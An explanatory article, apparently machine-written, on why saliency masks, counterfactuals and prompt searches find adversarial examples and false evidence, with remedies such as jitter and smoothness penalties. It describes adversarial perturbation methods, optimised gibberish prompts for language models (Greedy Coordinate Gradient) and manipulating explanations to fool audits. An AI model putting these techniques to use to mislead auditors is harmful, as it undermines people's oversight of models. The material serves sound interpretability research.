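# Adversarial Examples in Explanation Methods That Search Over Inputs

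## What does it mean to explain a prediction by searching over inputs?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of internal numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a particular photograph was classified as "tabby cat". One family of explanation methods therefore searches for a change to the input that affects the score in an informative way, and a person examines that change. The same approach works for text classifiers.

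The search can fail badly. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) shows a photograph that a classifier recognised with high confidence as a tabby cat, beside a mask, which is a grid of values that sets how much of each pixel to keep. Such a mask should show where the evidence for the cat lies, because applying it should remove that evidence and, with it, the prediction. This mask destroyed the prediction, but it changed the photograph so slightly that a person can barely see the difference, and the cat is still plainly there. A reader would learn nothing from it about which parts of a cat the classifier relies on.

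### Scores, gradients and a fixed model

To a computer, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, three brightness values per pixel. A classifier is a function that turns this list into one score per class. Networks for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, typically return 1,000 scores. A last step usually turns these into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. Whether a search uses scores or probabilities matters, because the probability of "cat" can rise when only the scores of other classes have fallen. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, therefore used the raw score in their search.

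The gradient of a score has one entry for each number in the input, which gives the rate at which the score changes when that number changes slightly and the rest stay fixed. For example, a toy classifier with two pixels and the score $3x_1 - x_2$ has the gradient (3, −1). At the input (0.2, 0.5) the score is 0.1. Adding a tenth of the gradient moves the input to (0.5, 0.4) and raises the score to 1.1. The gradient here is the same everywhere, but in a real network it differs from one image to the next and describes the score well only close by, as a tangent describes a curve. A search therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Steps against a quantity's gradient decrease the quantity (gradient descent), and steps along the gradient increase it (gradient ascent). An algorithm called backpropagation computes the whole gradient in a single backward pass through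 the network, so the procedure takes little compute.

Training a network uses the same method, but it keeps the images fixed and adjusts the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, until the scores fit the labels. Explaining a trained network by searching over inputs means changing the input while the weights stay fixed.

### Masks, counterfactuals and feature visualizations

An explanation search is an optimisation of this sort, usually done step by step from some starting input. It produces an input-space explanation, which is an input, or a change to an input, that we can show to a person and feed back to the model. Being able to feed it back is useful because anyone with access to the classifier can check that the change has the stated effect.

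The mask is one such product. A value of 1 keeps a pixel, and a value of 0 replaces it with something meant to be uninformative, such as an average colour, random noise or a blurred copy of the image. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for the smallest deletion that makes the prediction collapse. In its basic form, their search finds the mask $m$ that minimises

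$$\lambda \lVert 1-m \rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x, m)),$$

where $\Phi(x,m)$ is the image $x$ after masking, $f_c$ is the classifier's score for the class in question, and the first term adds up how much of the image the mask deletes. The number $\lambda$ sets the price of deletion. On a photograph of chocolate sauce the finished mask picked out a spoon, where one would have expected the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi then edited the image by hand and confirmed that hiding the spoon hurt the prediction more than hiding the jar. Their guess was that ImageNet's chocolate-sauce pictures contain more spoons than jars, and the images they looked through seemed to bear this out. That is the method at its best: it exposed an association in the classifier that nobody had asked for.

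Conversely, one can search for the smallest region that is enough by itself to produce the prediction. In an example from Dabkowski and Gal, a small patch showing part of a face with whiskers left a classifier more than 90% confident of "seal", though a person would have trouble recognising the animal from it.

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input that receives a different prediction. The standard illustration comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*: a bank tells an applicant that it refused the loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, and that at £45,000 it would have made the loan. To find such a statement by computer, they hold the weights fixed and look for an input $x'$ that minimises

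$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x').$$

Here $y'$ is the desired output, and $d$ measures how far $x'$ has moved from the original input $x$. The procedure raises $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to $y'$. Different random starting points can lead to different results, so one refusal may have several counterfactuals, and an applicant who cannot change their income might prefer one that leaves income unchanged. For an image classifier, $x'$ is another image.

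Feature visualization searches from scratch for an image that makes one unit's activation or one class score of a network as high as possible. Simonyan and colleagues maximised $S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$, the score of class $c$ for an image $I$ minus a penalty on extreme pixel values. They started with a blank image and added the average training image to the result. The image for "ostrich" is meant to show whatever the network has learned to associate with ostriches. Their images combine several aspects of a class's appearance in ways that a real photograph could not.

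### Attribution maps

An attribution map scores each pixel or word by how much it contributed to a prediction, and the reader sees the scores as a heat map over the original input. Like many widely used explanations, it doesn't involve searching for an input.

The simplest method uses the gradient itself. Simonyan and colleagues take its absolute size at each pixel, keep the largest value among the three colour channels, and display the result as a saliency map. This map can understate a feature's importance where the score levels off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, gives the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output climbs by 0.993, yet the gradient at $x = 1$ is only 0.034, so the map would show the function's only input as nearly irrelevant. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly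 and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which addresses this by accumulating the gradients along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image. The pixel scores then add up exactly to the difference between the two outputs. Grad-CAM instead takes the grids of activations from the last convolutional layer, weights each grid by its average effect on the class score, and enlarges the weighted sum into a coarse heat map.

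Two other methods sample altered inputs and need no gradient. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which deletes random words or greys out random patches, records the classifier's output each time, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving the most weight to samples nearest the original. LIME showed that a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from message headers. SHAP, which is based on game theory, credits each feature with its average effect on the score over all the orders in which one could add the features one by one. An exact calculation for $d$ features needs $2^d$ evaluations, so practical versions for arbitrary models estimate the averages from a sample.

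When a method samples altered inputs, the score may drop simply because a photograph with grey patches resembles nothing in the training data, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out. LIME, however, draws its altered inputs at random and keeps all of them, whatever their effect. An explanation search keeps only the input, out of an enormous number, that moves the score best for the size of the alteration, and this selection can favor adversarial examples.

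### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered so that the model's prediction changes although the visible content gives no reason for it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) discovered and named the phenomenon. It appeared in December 2013, the same month as the class pictures of Simonyan and colleagues, and used nearly the same method of holding a network fixed and optimising its input. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ such that the classifier assigns $x + r$ to a chosen wrong class. With AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet network, they altered correctly classified photographs so that the network labelled them "ostrich". The altered copies are hard to tell from the originals by eye. The search succeeded for every network and image they tried.

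Random changes do far less damage than optimised ones. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that they were hardly readable, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Optimised changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely separate data, although the rate varied considerably between pairs of networks.

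A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that one step is often enough. They computed the gradient of the network's error with respect to the image, kept only the sign of each entry, and moved every pixel value by the same tiny amount in the direction that increases the error. A step of 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record, changed the label that GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, gave a photograph. They attributed this to tiny effects adding up across many pixels. Theorists are still working on the problem. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts from an image of a panda that a network labels correctly and a near-identical copy that it gets wrong.

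Most of this literature defines adversarial examples by how small the change is. For judging explanations, it matters more that the change has no visible reason to affect the prediction. A mask may delete a fair amount of sky, for example, but affect the prediction because of the jagged edges it leaves there. False evidence is structure like this, which the search adds to an input and which changes the prediction without showing any recognisable feature.

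### With and without an attacker

Dabkowski and Gal's tabby cat example comes from a discussion of how to build good explanations and involves no attacker, although the word "adversarial" suggests one. Their mask shows that a search allowed to lower a score by any change to the image can produce an invisible change when that is easier to find than one that covers the cat.

The same thing happens in models small enough to inspect. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance-exam score and race, with race coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. They then searched for changes that would bring each student's prediction to the average. The search returned students whose race was 0.3, 0.9 or −0.3, values that satisfied the formula but had no meaning. When Wachter and colleagues forced the variable to be 0 or 1, the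 counterfactuals for black students changed their race to white, which revealed a real racial bias in the network. A race of 0.3 is easy to notice in a table with three columns, but the equivalent is invisible in a photograph with 150,528 numbers.

Deliberate deception is a separate hazard. Someone with a stake in the outcome, such as a company facing an audit of its model, can alter an input or the model itself to get the explanation they want. Attribution maps are vulnerable too, even though they involve no search for an input. Sarpong and Commey consider it well documented that manipulation can produce arbitrary maps while hardly changing the prediction. Restricting a search to smooth masks or realistic pictures may be enough when there is no attacker, but an attacker who knows the restriction can plan around it.

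### Faithfulness and plausibility

Both hazards are hard to spot because people judge explanations by how sensible they look. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what the model does. In their worst case, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual grounds.

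Users' reports that an explanation helped them do not show that it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking cases and distrust the others, and would make better decisions even though every highlight was meaningless. People also cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg think perfect faithfulness is unattainable because an explanation simplifies, so they argue for measuring degrees of faithfulness. Researchers have not agreed on how to do this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, since the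 available measures rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

The tabby-cat mask is an awkward case for these definitions. Fong and Vedaldi treat an explanation as a rule that predicts the model's output, and they measure its faithfulness by how often the rule is right. The rule "applying this mask to this photograph makes the prediction collapse" is perfectly accurate. But a viewer would naturally conclude that the masked pixels held the evidence for the cat, which is false. Fong and Vedaldi accept that such artifacts reveal something real about a network, but set them aside because they want to describe its behaviour in normal operation, where inputs like these almost never occur.

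The opposite mistake, accepting a mask because it looks right, is harder to catch. Nearly every viewer would accept a mask with a neat cat-shaped outline, but the outline is not evidence that the classifier used the cat's shape. A viewer's approval shows only that the mask is plausible, so testing whether the classifier used the shape requires further queries to the model.

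## Why does such a search find adversarial examples?

The nearly invisible mask over the tabby cat came from an ordinary search with an ordinary objective. Simple arithmetic accounts for much of it.

### Tiny changes add up

Take a classifier whose score is a plain weighted sum of the pixel values, $s(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, and let a search shift each value by at most $\varepsilon$. To raise the score as far as possible, it adds $\varepsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and subtracts $\varepsilon$ wherever the weight is negative. Every pixel value then contributes a gain, and the total is

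$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n,$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of pixel values. This is the argument that Goodfellow and colleagues gave for the existence of adversarial examples. How visible the change is depends on $\varepsilon$, which stays the same however large the image is, while the effect on the score grows in proportion to $n$.

Suppose that each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 photograph has a weight of size 0.01, and that $\varepsilon$ is 1/255 of the brightness range, one step in an 8-bit image. The score then moves by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. After the usual conversion to probabilities, a rise of 5.9 multiplies the odds of a class by about 365, which can raise its probability from 1% to 79% even though nobody could see the difference between the two photographs.

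If each shift instead has a random sign, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical movement is only $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, about 0.015, or nearly 400 times less. This is why random noise seldom produces an adversarial example. The gradient gives the sign of every weight, so a search that follows it can choose shifts whose contributions add up. Training on noisy inputs gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with random shifts added to every pixel, and their one-step attack still fooled it 86.2% of the time, compared with 89.4% for a network of the same type trained without noise.

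They also tried the attack on a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability), for which the argument is exact. The model told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and shifting each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range raised that to 99%. The shifts were plainly visible, because the digit images have only 784 pixels and each shift had to be much larger than in a photograph. But the pattern of shifts looked nothing like the difference between a 3 and a 7.

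### Why a penalty on size makes it worse

Explanation searches usually include a penalty on the size of the change, which should keep the explanation short and to the point. In the weighted-sum example it has the opposite effect. Suppose the penalty is the sum of the squared changes, and the search has to move the score by an amount $S$. If it shifts $k$ pixel values by $\delta$ each, with the right signs, then $S = 0.01\,k\delta$, and the penalty is

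$$k\delta^2 = 100\,S\,\delta.$$

For a given $S$, the penalty is proportional to $\delta$, so it is lowest when the search changes as many pixels as possible, each by as little as possible. Moving the score by 5.9 incurs a penalty of 2.3 if all 150,528 values change equally. If only 1,000 values change, each has to shift by more than half the brightness range, and the penalty is about 348.

Some searches penalise the sum of the absolute changes instead. That sum is $k\delta = 100\,S$ whatever the value of $k$, so spreading the change out doesn't affect the penalty. This penalty still favours invisible changes over the ones a person would find informative, because painting over part of a picture shifts neighbouring pixels together, whatever the signs of their weights. Painting over a patch of 50 by 50 pixels might shift 7,500 values by 0.5 each in the same direction, for a penalty of 3,750.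 If the signs within the patch are unrelated, the score typically moves by about 0.43. The invisible change moves the score by 5.9, for a penalty of 590. A real classifier's weights line up with objects to some extent, so covering the cat has more effect than this calculation suggests, but the effect would have to be much larger to compete with the invisible change.

The mask search of Fong and Vedaldi has the same weakness. Lowering a mask value slightly adds little penalty, and the search can lower just the values at pixels that support the prediction. Fong and Vedaldi found that their basic objective was "strongly attracted" by artifacts, so they restricted the shape of the mask.

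Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave almost like weighted sums, because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this. Many networks are piecewise linear, so along a straight line between two inputs, the output is a series of straight segments. If the linear account were exactly right, an image and its one-step adversarial copy would lie on the same segment. In the tests they lay on different segments, and the line towards the adversarial copy crossed more segments than a line in a random direction.

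This rules out $\varepsilon m n$ as a formula for how far a deep network's score will move, but it weakens the argument about searches less. A search that recomputes the gradient after every step needs a great many small effects to add up at each point along its path, but it doesn't need the network to be linear over the whole path.

### Training says nothing about most inputs

A trained classifier can have substantial weights on patterns that no real picture contains, partly because nothing in training removes those weights. Realistic inputs occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs. Researchers call this part the data manifold, and training adjusts a classifier only according to its errors there.

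A weighted sum of two features, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, shows how this happens. If $x_2$ is zero in every training example, $w_2$ never affects the error, so the gradient of the error with respect to $w_2$ is always zero and $w_2$ keeps its random initial value. The classifier may be perfect on all realistic inputs, but a search that is free to change $x_2$ can change the score by any amount through this random weight. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so a fine speckle of alternating light and dark pixels plays roughly the role of $x_2$.

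*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (Qin, Amariucai et al., 2023) shows how this can mislead someone who wants an explanation. In its example, a classifier separates red points from blue points in a plane with coordinates $x$ and $y$. The data determine only part of the boundary. The rest runs through empty space, where its position depends on things like the random initial weights and the settings of the training algorithm. To test whether $y$ matters, one might set it to zero for every point. This moves the points into the empty region, where the red ones fall on the wrong side of the boundary, and accuracy drops from 100% to 50%. The drop comes from an arbitrary part of the boundary, but it makes $y$ look like the decisive feature, even though $x$ alone is enough to reconstruct the original points.

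A single fixed replacement, zero, caused the error there, and a search for the replacement with the largest effect is even more likely to reach such a stretch of boundary. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, consider it inevitable that unconstrained optimisation of an input ends up outside the domain the network was trained on. Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work well on real data but not on other inputs.

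### Patterns that predict the label but that people can't see

Many adversarial examples fool several networks, as Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013. This suggests that arbitrary behaviour off the data manifold is not their only cause. If it were, a second network with different random initial weights would have different arbitrary stretches of boundary, and so ought to have different adversarial examples.

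*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes an explanation based on features, which it defines as any functions $f$ that turn an image into a number. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of $y \cdot f(x)$ is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an opponent makes the worst permitted small change to each image. Some features are useful but not robust. They help classify ordinary photographs, but a tiny change to the image can reverse them. Training rewards accuracy, so a classifier will use such features alongside ears and tails.

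Their main experiment tests whether adversarial changes contain features of this kind. They picked a different class for each training image, for example "cat" for a photograph of a dog. They altered the image very slightly until an ordinary classifier labelled it "cat", then stored it under that label. To a person, the resulting photographs look mislabelled. They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. If the alterations were meaningless quirks of the first classifier, the new one would have had nothing useful to learn.

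The classifier trained with the new labels learned a good deal. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, a classifier trained on the original images reached 95.3% accuracy. When the new label of each training image was chosen at random, accuracy on ordinary photographs was 63.3%, where guessing would give 10%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, the two accuracies were 96.6% and 87.9%.

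Gabriel Goh, in a response to the experiment, found that the alterations in the version with random labels had leaked a small amount of visible information about the new label, such as faint traces of cat features. Such a leak is much less likely to explain the results of a second version, in which Ilyas and colleagues relabelled the images by a fixed rule, so that, for example, all dogs became cats. A classifier that relied on visible features in this version would call every real dog a cat, yet accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the restricted ImageNet.

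The result also explains why some adversarial examples fool several networks, since networks trained on similar data will pick up similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. Adversarial examples made for the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

### Quirks of a single network

Later work has confirmed that some adversarial examples do not work this way, and Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that they all do. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with a fixed rule. They then made a second set of altered images with Preetum Nakkiran's method, which fools one network but leaves the output of similarly trained networks unchanged. Classifiers trained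 on these images scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing would achieve. So some adversarial changes, which Crawford and colleagues call adversarial bugs, contain no generally useful pattern.

To see how common such bugs are in ordinary attacks, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. For each successful adversarial example they measured how much the average output of the four copies differed between the original and the altered image, and divided this by the typical difference between real images of the two classes. A value near zero means that the other networks hardly registered the change. The share of successful adversarial examples with a value below 0.10 depended strongly on how large the attack was:

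| Largest change allowed per pixel value | Share that other networks hardly registered |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

This matters for explanations because a search that strongly penalises large changes looks for the smallest one that works, and quirks of a single network are most common among the smallest changes. The exact percentages come from one network design on small pictures, and Crawford and colleagues think there is no sharp boundary between the two types. They did find a difference when they slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured the examples. About 86% of those made to fool only one network went back to their original label, compared with fewer than 5% of ordinary adversarial examples from a fairly strong attack.

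The search may have found an accident of the network's weights or real evidence that the classifier uses on ordinary photographs, and a person looking at the picture can't tell which. Whether evidence that nobody can see should count as an explanation is a separate question.

### Deleting words until nothing sensible is left

Misleading explanations of this kind also occur in text, even though a reader can see every edit. The smallest possible edit to a sentence replaces, adds or removes a whole token (a word or a piece of one), whereas a pixel's value can shift by just 1/255.

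Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, studied a method called input reduction. It scores each word by how much the model's confidence in its prediction would fall without that word, which a gradient can estimate in one pass. It then deletes the least important word, rescores the rest, and repeats as long as the prediction stays the same. The remaining words should be the ones the prediction depends on.

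Feng and colleagues applied it to three tasks. In SQuAD, a model answers a question by picking out a phrase from a paragraph. In SNLI, it judges whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about a picture. They shortened only the question in SQuAD and VQA, and only the second sentence in SNLI, and searched over several orders of deletion to find the shortest remnant.

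Input reduction cut the SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Input reduction also cut "Two man is dancing on the street" to "dancing" in SNLI, and "What color is the flower?" to "flower?" in VQA. On average, the reduced inputs were 2.27 words long in SQuAD, 1.50 in SNLI and 2.30 in VQA.

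Feng and colleagues then gave the tasks to people, using 200 examples per task that the model had got right. One group saw the original text and another saw the remnant. In a separate test, people saw the original next to two shortened versions, one made by input reduction and the other by deleting words at random until the same number remained. They chose the shortened version they preferred.

| Task | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, remnant | Preferred the remnant to random deletion |
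|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 53.7% |
| SNLI, implied | 76.4% | 27.7% | 42.3% |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4% | 52.7% | 50.6% |
| SNLI, contradicted | 76.2% | 60.6% | 49.9% |
| VQA | 76.1% | 40.6% | 61.6% |

(The SQuAD accuracies are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping words.) Except in VQA, people found the remaining words little or no better than words left after random deletion. This is an adversarial example in reverse, because the prediction stays the same after the visible reason for it is removed.

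Feng and colleagues attribute this mainly to overconfidence. Training data contains no meaningless questions, so the model never learns to be uncertain about them. In one example, the search shortened the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", which came with a paragraph about two teams. It removed "Broncos" first. After that, the question no longer identified a team, but the model's confidence hardly changed. When they trained the models further to give uncertain answers to remnants, the average SQuAD remnant grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions. Training on randomly shortened questions had no such effect.

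That is good evidence for overconfidence, but I doubt overconfidence fully explains the SNLI results. Other researchers had found that a model can learn to predict many SNLI labels from the second sentence alone, because the people who wrote the sentences chose different words for different labels. So a remnant like "dancing" may contain a real statistical clue. Feng and colleagues also fed 150 SNLI remnants to a model with a different design, and it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. A clue in the data would explain this agreement more easily than a quirk of one model.

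### Optimised prompts for language models

The models in those experiments were small by current standards, but searches over prompts find similar oddities in modern language models. A prompt is the text that such a model continues, one token at a time. In the closest parallel to input reduction, *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) shows that deleting tokens from clear worked examples in a prompt until they look like gibberish can improve a model's performance on various tasks.

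Other searches replace tokens instead of deleting them. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a common method, uses the gradient to estimate which replacements would help, tries a sample of them, and keeps the best. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) used optimisation to find unintelligible prompts that produce much the same output as a natural prompt. These "evil twins" also work on other models, which again suggests shared patterns. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that when unreadable versions replaced the background text in question answering, models kept 82.0% of their original accuracy on one dataset and 61.6% on another.

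There are also signs of behaviour off the data manifold. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) compared optimised prompts with natural prompts that led to similar output, using 17 openly available models and a small one of their own. Where they could check the training data, the optimised prompts relied more on rare tokens. A simple classifier could also distinguish the two kinds of prompt using a small number of the model's internal activations.

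Unreadable text can still be informative. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) searched for short prompts that strongly activate one internal feature of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Three raters, one of them an author, judged whether they could recognise the feature's known pattern in the results. Greedy Coordinate Gradient usually produced gibberish, but the more strongly a prompt activated the feature, the more recognisable the pattern tended to be (a correlation of 0.645). Prompts that activated the feature more strongly than the strongest example from real text were mostly interpretable. Penalising unnatural text, as Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) had done in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, did not significantly improve the ratings. However, the raters could see the pattern's description and real examples, so the test doesn't show that they could have worked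 out the pattern from the prompt alone.

Conversely, readable text can work for no apparent reason. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write instructions about tone, ritual or persona, rejected any that contained words related to the task, and repeatedly varied the ones that gave the best results. With these irrelevant instructions, Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model they tested, averaged 73.2% accuracy over seven benchmarks, compared with 68.0% for a method that optimises relevant instructions. For three smaller models, the irrelevant instructions were roughly level with the best ordinary prompts. Most of them did not carry over to other models or tasks. For example, OLMo-3-7B scored 14.2% on school arithmetic with an irrelevant instruction selected on medical questions, compared with 89.7% with one selected on arithmetic problems.

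## How does a search for a mask create false evidence, and what prevents it?

A search for a mask can add patterns to a picture. A mask value of 1 keeps a pixel, 0 replaces it with something uninformative, and values in between blend the two. If a pixel has brightness 0.9 and the replacement is a mid-grey of 0.5, a mask value of 0.99 turns the pixel into 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.896. This shift of 0.004 is about one step in an 8-bit image. By choosing which pixels to shift, the search can draw a faint pattern over the whole photograph. With mask values near 0 it can also draw strong outlines, because a visible border appears wherever kept pixels meet replaced ones.

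### Deletion, preservation and what fills the gap

Fong and Vedaldi call their basic search for the smallest deletion the deletion game. In the preservation game, the search keeps as little as possible while holding the score up, which means minimising

$$\lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 - f_c(\Phi(x, m)).$$

Deletion seems more vulnerable to artifacts than preservation. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) tried both in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* and saw more artifacts with deletion. They suspect that deletion is an easier problem. With 1,000 classes, a deletion search can lower the probability of "goose" by raising the probability of any of the other 999, while a preservation search has to keep the probability of "goose" itself high.

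None of the usual replacements for deleted pixels (an average colour, random noise or a blur) is neutral. They can add evidence for a class, which Dabkowski and Gal call introduced evidence. For example, if the replacement colour is green, the classifier may treat the patch as grass and raise the probability of "giraffe". Blur adds less evidence but also removes less, since a seashore or a mountain range is still recognisable when blurred.

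Even a plain grey image is neutral for only some networks. In *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) measured how evenly several ImageNet classifiers spread their probabilities over the 1,000 classes when given a uniform grey image. They used entropy, which is 6.91 for a perfectly even spread. AlexNet's entropy was 6.90, but GoogLeNet's was only 4.08, equivalent to an even spread over about 59 classes.

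### Swirls on a cup and shapes in the sky

Fong and Vedaldi show two photographs that GoogLeNet classified correctly and with high confidence until their basic search altered them. In the photograph of a cup, the search applied all three kinds of replacement together, and the resulting mask left the cup in place but added intricate swirls along its rim. In the photograph of a pole against the sky, the search used a constant colour and put sharp, unnatural shapes into the sky instead of deleting the pole. Constant colours and noise caused more of these artifacts than blur did, since they can create hard contrasts.

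A person can see these shapes, unlike the faint pattern that destroyed Dabkowski and Gal's "tabby cat" prediction, but they are almost as misleading. Someone who looked only at the mask for the pole would conclude that the classifier had relied on the sky. That isn't absurd, because classifiers do rely on context, such as the spoon beside the chocolate sauce. But Fong and Vedaldi had confirmed the spoon's role with an edit they made by hand, not one found by a search.

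### Jitter, smoothness and low resolution

Their remedy adds two terms to the deletion objective and makes the mask coarser. The search now minimises

$$\lambda_1 \lVert 1-m \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_u \lVert \nabla m(u) \rVert_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f_c(\Phi(x(\cdot-\tau), m))\big].$$

The last term is the class score averaged over jitter, meaning random shifts $\tau$ of the image relative to the mask by up to three pixels. A pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with the pixels beneath it loses its effect when the image moves by one pixel, while a mask that covers the cat still covers most of it.

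The middle term is a total-variation penalty, which adds up how much the mask changes from each pixel to the next. Fong and Vedaldi set $\lambda_1 = 10^{-4}$, $\lambda_2 = 10^{-2}$ and $\beta = 3$, so the penalty grows with the cube of each change. If a full-resolution mask deletes a sharp-edged square of 50 by 50 pixels, it jumps from 1 to 0 at about 200 places, and the penalty is 200 × 0.01 = 2. The class score here is a probability, which can fall by at most 1, so the penalty for a sharp-edged square of this size always exceeds the drop in score. If the edge slopes over ten pixels instead, each of the ten steps is 0.1, its cube is 0.001, and the total penalty drops to 0.02. The finished masks therefore have soft outlines, and thin swirls incur too large a penalty to remain.

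However, the cube makes the penalty nearly useless against faint patterns. A mask of 224 by 224 values in which every second value is 0.98 and the rest are 1 has a total-variation penalty of about 0.008 and a deletion penalty of about 0.05, which are small penalties for destroying a prediction. The search can't produce such a pixel-by-pixel pattern because it adjusts a grid of only 28 by 28 values, which the method enlarges by a factor of 8 and then blurs, so each value governs a block of 8 by 8 pixels.

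To check the results, Fong and Vedaldi smoothed the finished masks further, converted them to binary masks (only 0s and 1s), and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet images. The class probability fell quickly with all three kinds of replacement, although the search had used only blur. A mask that depended on fine detail, or on one particular replacement, would probably have failed this test.

The remedy reduces the mask's resolution. The method produced no useful masks for very small objects, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to the two penalties. A mask made of blurred 8-pixel blocks also can't cover a thin pole without covering a strip of sky on either side. The user has to choose two weights, an exponent, a grid size and a range of shifts. In later tests, Chang and colleagues found that a stronger total-variation penalty removed more artifacts but could also erase real signal.

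### Training a network to draw the masks

Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network that takes an image and a class and returns a mask in one pass, which avoids a separate search for each image. It processes more than a hundred images per second. Its training objective combines deletion, preservation and a total-variation penalty. For each training image, they replaced the removed pixels with a heavily blurred copy half the time and with a random colour plus noise otherwise. Because the same network is trained on 250,000 images, it cannot easily fit a pattern to the quirks of a single photograph. Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that it could still, in theory, learn to produce adversarial masks.

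Each classifier needs its own masking network, which is built on a ResNet-50 pretrained to recognise ImageNet objects. In early training runs, the network masked the dominant object in the picture regardless of which class was requested. Dabkowski and Gal fixed this by requesting a false class 30% of the time and rewarding an empty mask in those cases. The early failure suggests that a neat outline may depend as much on what the masking network had already learned about objects as on the classifier under study.

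### Fixing the area in advance

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, object to the weights themselves. A class score, an area and a measure of smoothness have no common unit, so nobody can say what a particular trade-off among them means, and masks made with different weights are hard to compare. They fix the area beforehand and search for the best mask of that size:

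$$m_a = \operatorname*{argmax}_{m \in \mathcal{M},\ \lVert m \rVert_1 = a|\Omega|} \Phi(m \otimes x).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the class score, $m \otimes x$ is the image with everything outside the mask blurred, $|\Omega|$ is the number of pixels, and $a$ is the share of the image to keep. Repeating the search with $a$ from 5% to 80% shows how small a region can be and still score as high as the whole image.

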